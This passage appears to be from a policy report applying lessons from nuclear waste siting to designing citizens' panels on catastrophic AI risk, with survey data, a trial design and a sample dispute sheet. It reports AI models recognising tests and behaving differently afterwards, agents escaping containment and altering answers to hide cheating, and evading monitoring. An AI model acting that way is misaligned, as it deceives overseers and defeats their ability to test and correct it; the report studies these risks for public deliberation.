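Surveys about nuclear waste are directly relevant but cannot easily show what causes trust. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman drew on surveys that asked more than 3,000 Americans what they associated with an underground nuclear waste store. More than half of the answers were plainly negative, such as "danger" and "death", and only about 1 per cent were positive. The researchers connected this dread to distrust of the US Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain, and doubted that technical reassurance could overcome it.

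The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought that such accounts overstated the importance of trust. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he argued that people can trust experts and still worry about effects that science has not discovered. Admitting ignorance may help if distrust is the main problem, but it could confirm people's fear if they mainly fear the unknown. They would then need to hear what the engineers have done about possible unknown effects.

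Surveys taken at one time can't show whether distrust makes people think a repository is dangerous. People who already oppose nuclear power may both fear the repository and distrust the company building it, which would produce the same correlation.

Later surveys often measured different things. In a European Commission survey published in 2008, about seven in ten people agreed there was no safe way to get rid of highly radioactive waste. In Östhammar, 82 per cent supported SKB's plans in 2020, and about 77 per cent of those who took part in Ignace's 2024 poll were willing to go ahead. The two local polls measured acceptance in places that had spent years considering a repository, so they do not show that Europeans or Canadians in general have become less worried.

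### Why comparing countries is not enough

Comparing the four national programmes could be a misleading test of whether Sweden's openness explains its success, because trust can differ between countries whatever their authorities say. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 people in Germany and Greece each read one of three texts about radio-frequency fields, such as those from mobile phones. Trust in the authorities did not depend on the text, but it was lower in Greece. If the two countries' authorities had each used a different text, comparing the countries would have wrongly suggested that the German text built more trust.

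The waste programmes also differed in many ways, including trust in the regulator, payments to communities, funding for reviews and the hosts' experience of nuclear work. With only four countries, several explanations fit the results equally well.

Volunteer siting also makes it harder to tell whether openness builds trust, because reluctant communities leave. If ten towns enter a process with support ranging from 30 to 75 per cent, and every town below 50 per cent withdraws, average support among the remaining towns will be higher than it was at the start, even if nobody has changed their mind. Canada went from 22 potential sites to two, so high support in Ignace is weak evidence of what NWMO's presentations achieved.

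Comparing one country before and after a reform removes some of these differences, but governments rarely change one thing at a time. Britain changed several rules together after the West Cumbria siting process failed, so if the next community agrees to host a repository, nobody will be able to tell which change mattered.

Cases can still refute sweeping claims. West Cumbria, for example, disproves the idea that public engagement guarantees consent. Cases also reveal failures that nobody would think to test in an experiment, such as choosing witnesses with stickers.

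### Grading the methods

The grades below rate the evidence for each claim, not how sensible the method is. "Strong" means several randomised experiments on the claim itself, and "moderate" means one or two, or experiments on a similar problem. "Weak" means case histories or surveys without a comparison group, and "untested" means that the claim rests on practitioners' judgment or that researchers measured something else.

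| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a numerical range does little harm to trust in the source | Large experiments in many countries, and one on a news website | Strong |
| A balanced text earns more trust from sceptics than a persuasive one | Two experiments, one about nuclear power | Moderate |
| Admitting uncertainty early limits the loss of trust if the evidence changes | Short experiments on vaccines | Moderate |
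| Stating the weight of expert opinion prevents people from misreading a dispute | Experiments on vaccines and climate change | Moderate |
| Starting with values helps people find common ground | Agreement between twelve Canadian sessions | Weak |
| Combining expert scores with public weights makes a decision more credible | Evaluations of one British committee | Weak |
| Stretching and independent review expose weak claims | Swedish case histories, some written by the organisers | Weak |
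| A right to refuse makes people more willing to trust the process | Case histories from several countries | Weak |
| Staged decisions reassure people who doubt the models | Conditions that Canadian participants attached to their ratings | Weak |
| Pictures of time improve understanding | Experiments that measured perceived risk instead | Untested |
| Natural analogues, worst-case doses and stories about future people improve understanding | Practitioners' experience | Untested |

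The case for a right to refuse does not depend on how strongly the evidence shows that it builds trust, because people can deserve a say over a hazard near their homes regardless. The methods for improving understanding have no separate justification like this, so the lack of evidence for them is a better reason to hesitate.

### A trial of how to present a dispute

The copper dispute suggests an experiment. Researchers could invent a repository company and ask groups of ten people to judge its safety case in a half-day online session. Half of the groups would hear two opposing scientists speak for equal time. The others would receive a joint statement from the same scientists, setting out the exact claim in dispute, what each side concedes, how many specialists hold each view and what radiation dose would result if each side were right.

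The researchers would also vary the quality of the company's work. Half of the groups in each condition would see a sound safety case, and half would see one with a serious flaw that a careful reader could find, such as a calculation that omits the failures most likely to exceed the dose limit. The main result would be the effect on warranted trust:

(trust in sound case − trust in flawed case, with joint statement) − (trust in sound case − trust in flawed case, with speeches)

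A positive result would mean the joint statement helped people tell good work from bad. Before and after the session, everyone would also answer factual questions and say whether the repository should go ahead, so the researchers could report understanding and acceptance separately.

The trial would need about 1,400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, if they all answered independently. It would need more because people who talk together influence one another. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers lay between groups, groups of ten would require 1.45 times as many people, or about 2,000 in 200 groups. Six months later, the researchers could tell everyone that a new finding had overturned part of the safety case and see which groups lost more trust in the company.

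An invented company has no history, so a waste agency would still need to test the method on its own public. NWS could randomly split the households in a candidate area into two halves, send each half a different version of a booklet, and then ask both halves the same survey questions. Both versions could contain every fact residents are entitled to know and differ only in how they explain the dispute.

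## Applying the lessons to lay panels on AI catastrophe

Organisers of lay panels on AI may not be able to wait for trials like these, because governments already intervene in the release of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over fears about cyberattacks.

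Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they usually mean weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser include the early nuclear weapons complex among three precedents and warn that no historical case is a perfect analogy. Claudia Chwalisz began her argument for public deliberation, in an address that appears in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, with the physicist Richard Feynman's reflections on the atomic bomb.

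Nuclear waste is a better guide to explaining a disputed hazard to lay people, since waste agencies had to do this in public for decades. A workshop chapter from the US National Academies has already applied lessons from waste siting in Belgium and Sweden to another industry. The comparison with AI panels that follows and the panel design are both inferences from the waste record, and neither has experimental support.

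### Comparing the two hazards

Catastrophic AI risk includes the danger that people might use AI to build weapons or attack essential services. It also includes loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| | Used fuel | Catastrophic AI risk |
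|---|---|---|
| What experts agree on | How fast the fuel decays, and that people must keep it isolated | AI is improving quickly, and nobody can guarantee that it will follow instructions |
| Accepted models | Safety cases and dose limits, though experts dispute some of the inputs | None for loss of control |
| How fast evidence changes | Over years or decades | Within months |
| Whether the hazard exists | Yes, and the fuel has to go somewhere | Partly; the worst scenarios depend on more capable systems |
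| Who gains | Electricity users and reactor owners; hosts, through jobs and payments | Developers, investors and users |
| Whether people can reverse a decision | Yes, at a growing cost, while the repository is open | Yes, if the company runs the model itself; no, if anyone can download it |
| Whether a community can refuse | Often, if it is the proposed host | No |

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. If an organiser finishes the briefing material six months before a panel votes, then at that rate agents will be completing tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long by the day of the vote. By comparison, the plutonium-239 in nuclear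 waste loses about 0.0014 per cent of its atoms in six months.

A repository is also passive. Pasi Tuohimaa of Posiva told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that there would be no sign of the Finnish repository on the surface and nobody would know it was there. A canister corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it. AI models, by contrast, increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. People also respond to AI, for example by looking for ways around its safeguards.

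SKB could calculate the radiation dose if every canister failed, which let people discuss the worst case without agreeing on how likely it was. Specialists have no comparable calculation for loss of control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still includes methods for assessing loss of control among its subjects for research.

Canadians in 2004 had to decide what to do with fuel that already existed. Nobody has to build a more capable AI model, so a lay panel on AI can reasonably ask whether to create the hazard at all. The panel should also hear that a country that decides against building one remains exposed to models from elsewhere and may give up real benefits in medicine and science.

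### What experts disagree about

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's wishes, and how much access people will give them. Sceptics argue either that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

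The report, published in February 2026 using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. By September its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was describing a more worrying situation. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that leading companies' agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered answers to hide their cheating. A panel that read only the February report would have an outdated picture of what agents do, though this doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong about permanent loss of control.

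Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, so organisers should not count the two reports and the speech as three independent opinions, even though both reports had many other contributors.

Surveys give very different numbers, partly because they ask different questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
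| AI risk experts, late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5%; 12% with practical precautions |
| Specialists who were worried about AI | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | The same | 0.12% |

The late 2025 figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks, each rating only those in their own field. With no new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 10 per cent or more for 18 of the risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it stayed above 10 per cent for five.

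A lay panel needs the definition of catastrophe before it hears any percentage. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count. A journalist could easily misreport the result as "experts see a one in five chance of doom by 2030". Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Those tournaments also had different participants, which may explain part of the gap.

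Averages can mislead too. If nine researchers answer 5 per cent and one answers 95 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 14 per cent. The 2023 survey shows the same pattern, with a mean about three times the median. An organiser who presents only one of these figures makes the profession look calmer or more alarmed than it is.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are. They also caution that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

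However, a good track record doesn't settle whom to believe about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people whose predictions could be checked by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute still wants to know whether people who are good at forecasting the next few years hold different views about long-term existential risk.

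Discussion alone may not bring sceptics and people worried about AI catastrophe together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 specialists and forecasters who disagreed to look for the source of their dispute. Neither group moved far towards the other, even after extensive discussion. The worried group still put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. A lay panel should not expect to resolve the same dispute in a weekend.

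A lay panel can learn what kind of disagreement it is hearing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the root causes of disagreement about existential risk from AI. About 40 per cent concerned causal models, meaning beliefs about how one thing leads to another. Forecasts accounted for 26 per cent, facts for 19 per cent, and definitions and values together for only about 15 per cent. Presenting the dispute as optimists against pessimists would therefore miss most of it. The Canadian workbook did something similar when it presented a scientific dispute as a difference in outlook.

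Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about who is exposed to AI risks as mainly factual, but disagreement about who is responsible for addressing them as mainly about values. Their experts thought the public and users were the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible.

### Public panels on AI

Much of the public writing about AI panels in 2026 argued for holding them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about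 the idea.

These proposals cannot show how lay participants respond to evidence about catastrophe. To learn that from a past panel, an organiser would need its briefing material, a record of its participants' views beforehand and its final vote. Without all three, nobody can tell whether the panel changed anyone's mind, or why.

Landemore's assembly would avoid the problem Canada had, where the implementer ran its own consultation. The drawback of its independence from governments is that none would have promised to respond. Judging by the waste programmes, organisers would probably do well to settle before the first meeting whether governments will respond, since people in South Australia and France objected when they suspected that their answers would not count.

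*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey data from an event at Harvard University rather than a panel. The audience arrived with a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent for AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is rough because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal between the surveys. Even so, an organiser who recruits by open invitation could easily fill a panel with people who already expect disaster.

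Recruiters should therefore ask about AI risk before selecting a panel, as the pollsters did about nuclear energy for the Canadian dialogue. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public, including one about AI killing more than 10 per cent of humanity. If recruiters used its wording, they could easily compare a panel's starting views with those groups' answers.

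### Which methods carry over

| Method | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with values | Yes | People can weigh delay against danger without knowing how a model works |
| Stating what a dispute turns on | Yes | Most of the dispute concerns causes, forecasts and facts, which specialists can set out separately |
| Independent reviewers | With changes | Developers control access to the models and much of the data |
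| Staged decisions with triggers for review | With changes | Capabilities may change before the next scheduled review |
| Assuming that a barrier has failed | With changes | Testers can switch off safeguards, but cannot calculate the total harm that would follow |
| Natural analogues | No | No AI system has a long history, and new systems may behave differently from old ones |
| Local veto | No | A model released in one country can affect people everywhere |

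A panel that starts with values should also consider a case in which two popular values conflict, as the Canadian dialogue suggests. For example, a new AI model might make a cancer drug available a year sooner, but testers want six months to find out whether the model also helps people make biological weapons. Participants could say how long the company should wait and what would change their answer.

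Independent review is harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear waste in Sweden. A geologist hired by Oskarshamn could read SKB's reports and inspect the rock. A reviewer of an AI model needs access to it before release, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to withhold important information. The UN's scientific panel adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A levy on developers could pay for reviewers, but a body that the developers do not control should hold the money, and the law should require developers to give reviewers access to the model.

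Swedish regulators can set reviews before construction, trial operation and routine operation because each stage takes years. Reviews of AI decisions need triggers that can bring them forward. The government could reopen a decision when a model passes an agreed capability test, when AI agents cause a serious incident, or when a reviewer can no longer rule out a danger that the government had assumed was absent. Somebody must have a duty to act when a trigger is met, or the trigger will have no effect.

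The amount of evidence required should also depend on how easily people could undo the decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it later, but if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download them and the company cannot recall them. Publishing the weights is therefore more like sealing a repository than starting to fill one, and should require more evidence.

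AI has no equivalent of the old uranium deposits. Panels can learn from historical cases, such as those Aidinoff and Kaiser discuss, how scientists and governments behaved under pressure, but not how a new model will behave.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Canada, Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom among countries that have embraced local consent in deciding where to put nuclear waste. A town can refuse a data centre and a hospital can refuse to use a model, but neither refusal protects people from a model that someone else releases. The nearest substitute for a veto is a government promise to respond publicly to the panel by a set date and give reasons for anything it rejects. This is much weaker than a veto, and organisers should tell participants this on the first morning.

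### A four-day panel of 40 people

Suppose a parliament asks 40 people whether governments should require approval before companies release the most capable AI models. The organiser can use DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* for the general logistics. It covers the budget, timeline and choice of participants, and incorporates the OECD's principles of good practice.

The organiser selects people by lot, balancing age, sex, education, region and initial view of AI risk. No developer or campaign group runs the sessions or writes the briefing alone. To avoid offering a single option, the panel considers four:

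- Companies decide for themselves when to release a model.
- Companies must give a regulator notice and their test results, but do not need permission.
- Companies need a regulator's approval.
- Nobody may release more capable models until parliament agrees to allow it.

"Approval" is too vague to vote on unless participants know who would test the models, which models would count as the most capable, and what would happen if the tests were not finished by the deadline. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed regulator would let through models it had not finished testing. The question also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, although an agent could escape control there too. The organiser should tell participants who set that limit and pass on their comments about it.

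The panel meets over two weekends, two weeks apart.

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants record their views privately, hear who is paying and who will respond, and discuss cases where values conflict | Specialists explain how companies build, test and release models; participants go through the four options |
| 2 | Two specialists who disagree present a joint dispute sheet and answer questions | Participants question a developer, a regulator and a critic of regulation, then list questions for two independent reviewers |
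| 3 | Reviewers answer in writing and in person; the organiser reports what has changed since the first weekend; participants check their understanding | Small groups apply each option to three invented models, one of them open-weight |
| 4 | Participants write down their reasons, link each to the option it supports, and choose triggers for review | Participants say whether they would accept losing the vote as fair, then vote privately on every option; anyone may add a dissent |

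The two weeks between weekends give the reviewers time to look things up, but they also expose participants to newspapers and friends. That exposure is a drawback, though a panel whose reasoning does not hold up in ordinary conversation would have trouble persuading anyone else.

The draft dispute sheet below follows the steps developed for the copper dispute. Both specialists would have to correct and sign it before anyone used it.

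| Heading | Draft text |
|---|---|
| The claim | Within five years, AI systems could act outside human control in a way that people cannot reverse. |
| Why some specialists find it plausible | AI agents are getting better at long tasks and sometimes act against instructions. Nobody has a reliable method of preventing this. |
| Why others find it implausible | AI systems will not gain all the abilities they would need, or people will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. |
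| What both sides accept | Some agents have broken instructions. No AI system has escaped human control permanently. |
| What the dispute turns on | What future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to do it against people's wishes, and how much access people will give them. |
| How many hold each view | We have no count for this exact claim. In 2023, at least half of 1,321 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline, at 5 per cent or less. Some put it much higher. |
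| What would change minds | Doubters: independent testers repeatedly find a model that can evade realistic monitoring for days. Worried specialists: inspectors reliably find harmful goals that other researchers have deliberately hidden in very capable models. |
| Why it matters for your vote | Approval reduces this risk only if the tests can detect it. Approval may also reduce other risks, such as help with cyberattacks. |

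The last row may matter most. A participant who thinks loss of control is science fiction could still want approval because of cyberattacks. Another who fears it greatly might prefer a halt to approval because models can recognise a test. Their positions on the dispute do not determine their votes, so the panel can reach a decision without settling it.

#### Wording for what is unknown

Giving a numerical range does little harm to trust in its source. But the figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent come from two different groups, and the wording should make clear that the gap between them reflects a difference in belief, not a margin of error around a measurement.

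| Kind of doubt | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Technical uncertainty | "The length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for a year, the tasks would be about three to eight times as long. We do not know whether it will continue." |
| Expert disagreement | "One group of specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. A group of mostly forecasters put it at about 0.1 per cent. These are judgments, and nobody can check them against past cases." |
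| Ignorance | "A new model may be able to do things that nobody has thought to test. We cannot give you a list of them or say how likely they are." |

An organiser should follow each statement of uncertainty with what people could do about it. If some of a model's abilities are untested, for example, the company could first release it to a small number of users, so that it would be easier to withdraw. Participants could then judge whether the precaution is good enough instead of concluding that the specialists know nothing.

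#### Checks on understanding

On the third morning, participants answer a few questions alone and explain their reasoning to a neighbour. Four questions would cover the likeliest mistakes.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030. Does that mean extinction? | No. A loss of more than $100 billion would be enough to count. |
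| A model passes every safety test. Is it safe? | Not necessarily. It may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have missed something. |
| The median estimate is 5 per cent and the mean is 16. Did most researchers answer 16 or more? | No. At least half answered 5 or less. |
| A company withdraws an open-weight model. Can people still use it? | Yes, if they have already downloaded it. |

If fewer than 32 of the 40 panellists get a question right, the organiser goes back over it before the panel continues. The 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand prevents the organiser from declaring success whatever the results.

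To check whether participants' trust is warranted, the organiser also shows them two invented safety summaries. One is sound, but in the other the company counts a test as passed even though its own notes show that the model had recognised it was being tested. Participants who trust both equally have learned to trust how a summary is presented rather than the evidence in it.

#### What to do with the vote

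With a panel of 40 people, chance alone could put the result about 15 percentage points away from how the whole population would vote after the same four days. A vote of 24 to 16 for approval is therefore poor evidence of what an informed public would want. The panel's reasons and conditions are more useful to parliament than the percentage, especially if people who voted differently share some of them.

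The verdict also needs an expiry date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. Soon afterwards, the organiser could bring the same 40 people back for a day to reread their reasons and say which still hold. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar with experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it returned to a question about AI's effect on society that it first asked in the summer of 2025.

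### Objections to the analogy

Slovic, Flynn and Layman found in surveys that nuclear waste frightens people. If an organiser introduces AI as the new nuclear waste, participants may transfer that dread to AI before they hear any evidence. People who doubt the risk of AI catastrophe could fairly call this framing biased, because the danger from future AI is disputed and the danger from used fuel is not.

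The organiser can avoid most of this by never mentioning nuclear waste to the panel, since participants don't need to know where the idea for a dispute sheet came from. This does not remove every bias, though. The methods were designed for a hazard with almost no benefits, so they may lead participants to give too little attention to what people lose by waiting. The panel should therefore hear a specialist on these losses and discuss a case like the cancer drug.

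A more serious objection is that the analogy suggests there is plenty of time. Finland has still not put its first fuel underground, almost 27 years after Eurajoki's council voted. An AI company may release several generations of models in the time a waste agency takes to finish a feasibility study. Anyone who copied the timetable along with the methods would produce advice about systems no longer in use.

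Nuclear waste programmes took decades because they had to drill, obtain licences and find a host community, none of which an AI panel has to do. Their public meetings were often short. The Canadian dialogue took nine hours, and the French citizens' panel met over three weekends. But Oskarshamn's politicians became effective questioners through twenty years of practice, which no four-day panel can match. A standing panel that replaced a third of its members each year would keep some experience and could meet at short notice.

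The need to act quickly can also be a poor excuse for excluding the public. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt ineffective rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. A four-day panel adds little to either risk if ministers plan it in advance. If ministers must act sooner, they can impose a temporary rule and ask the panel whether to keep it.

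Waste programmes also usually had one implementer, one main regulator and a site that could not move. AI companies compete across borders, and a country with strict rules may lose companies or users to other countries. Waste programmes offer little guidance on this problem, and work on nuclear weapons and treaties may be more useful. A national panel can still say what it would want from its own government if other countries agreed to the same rule, and if they did not.
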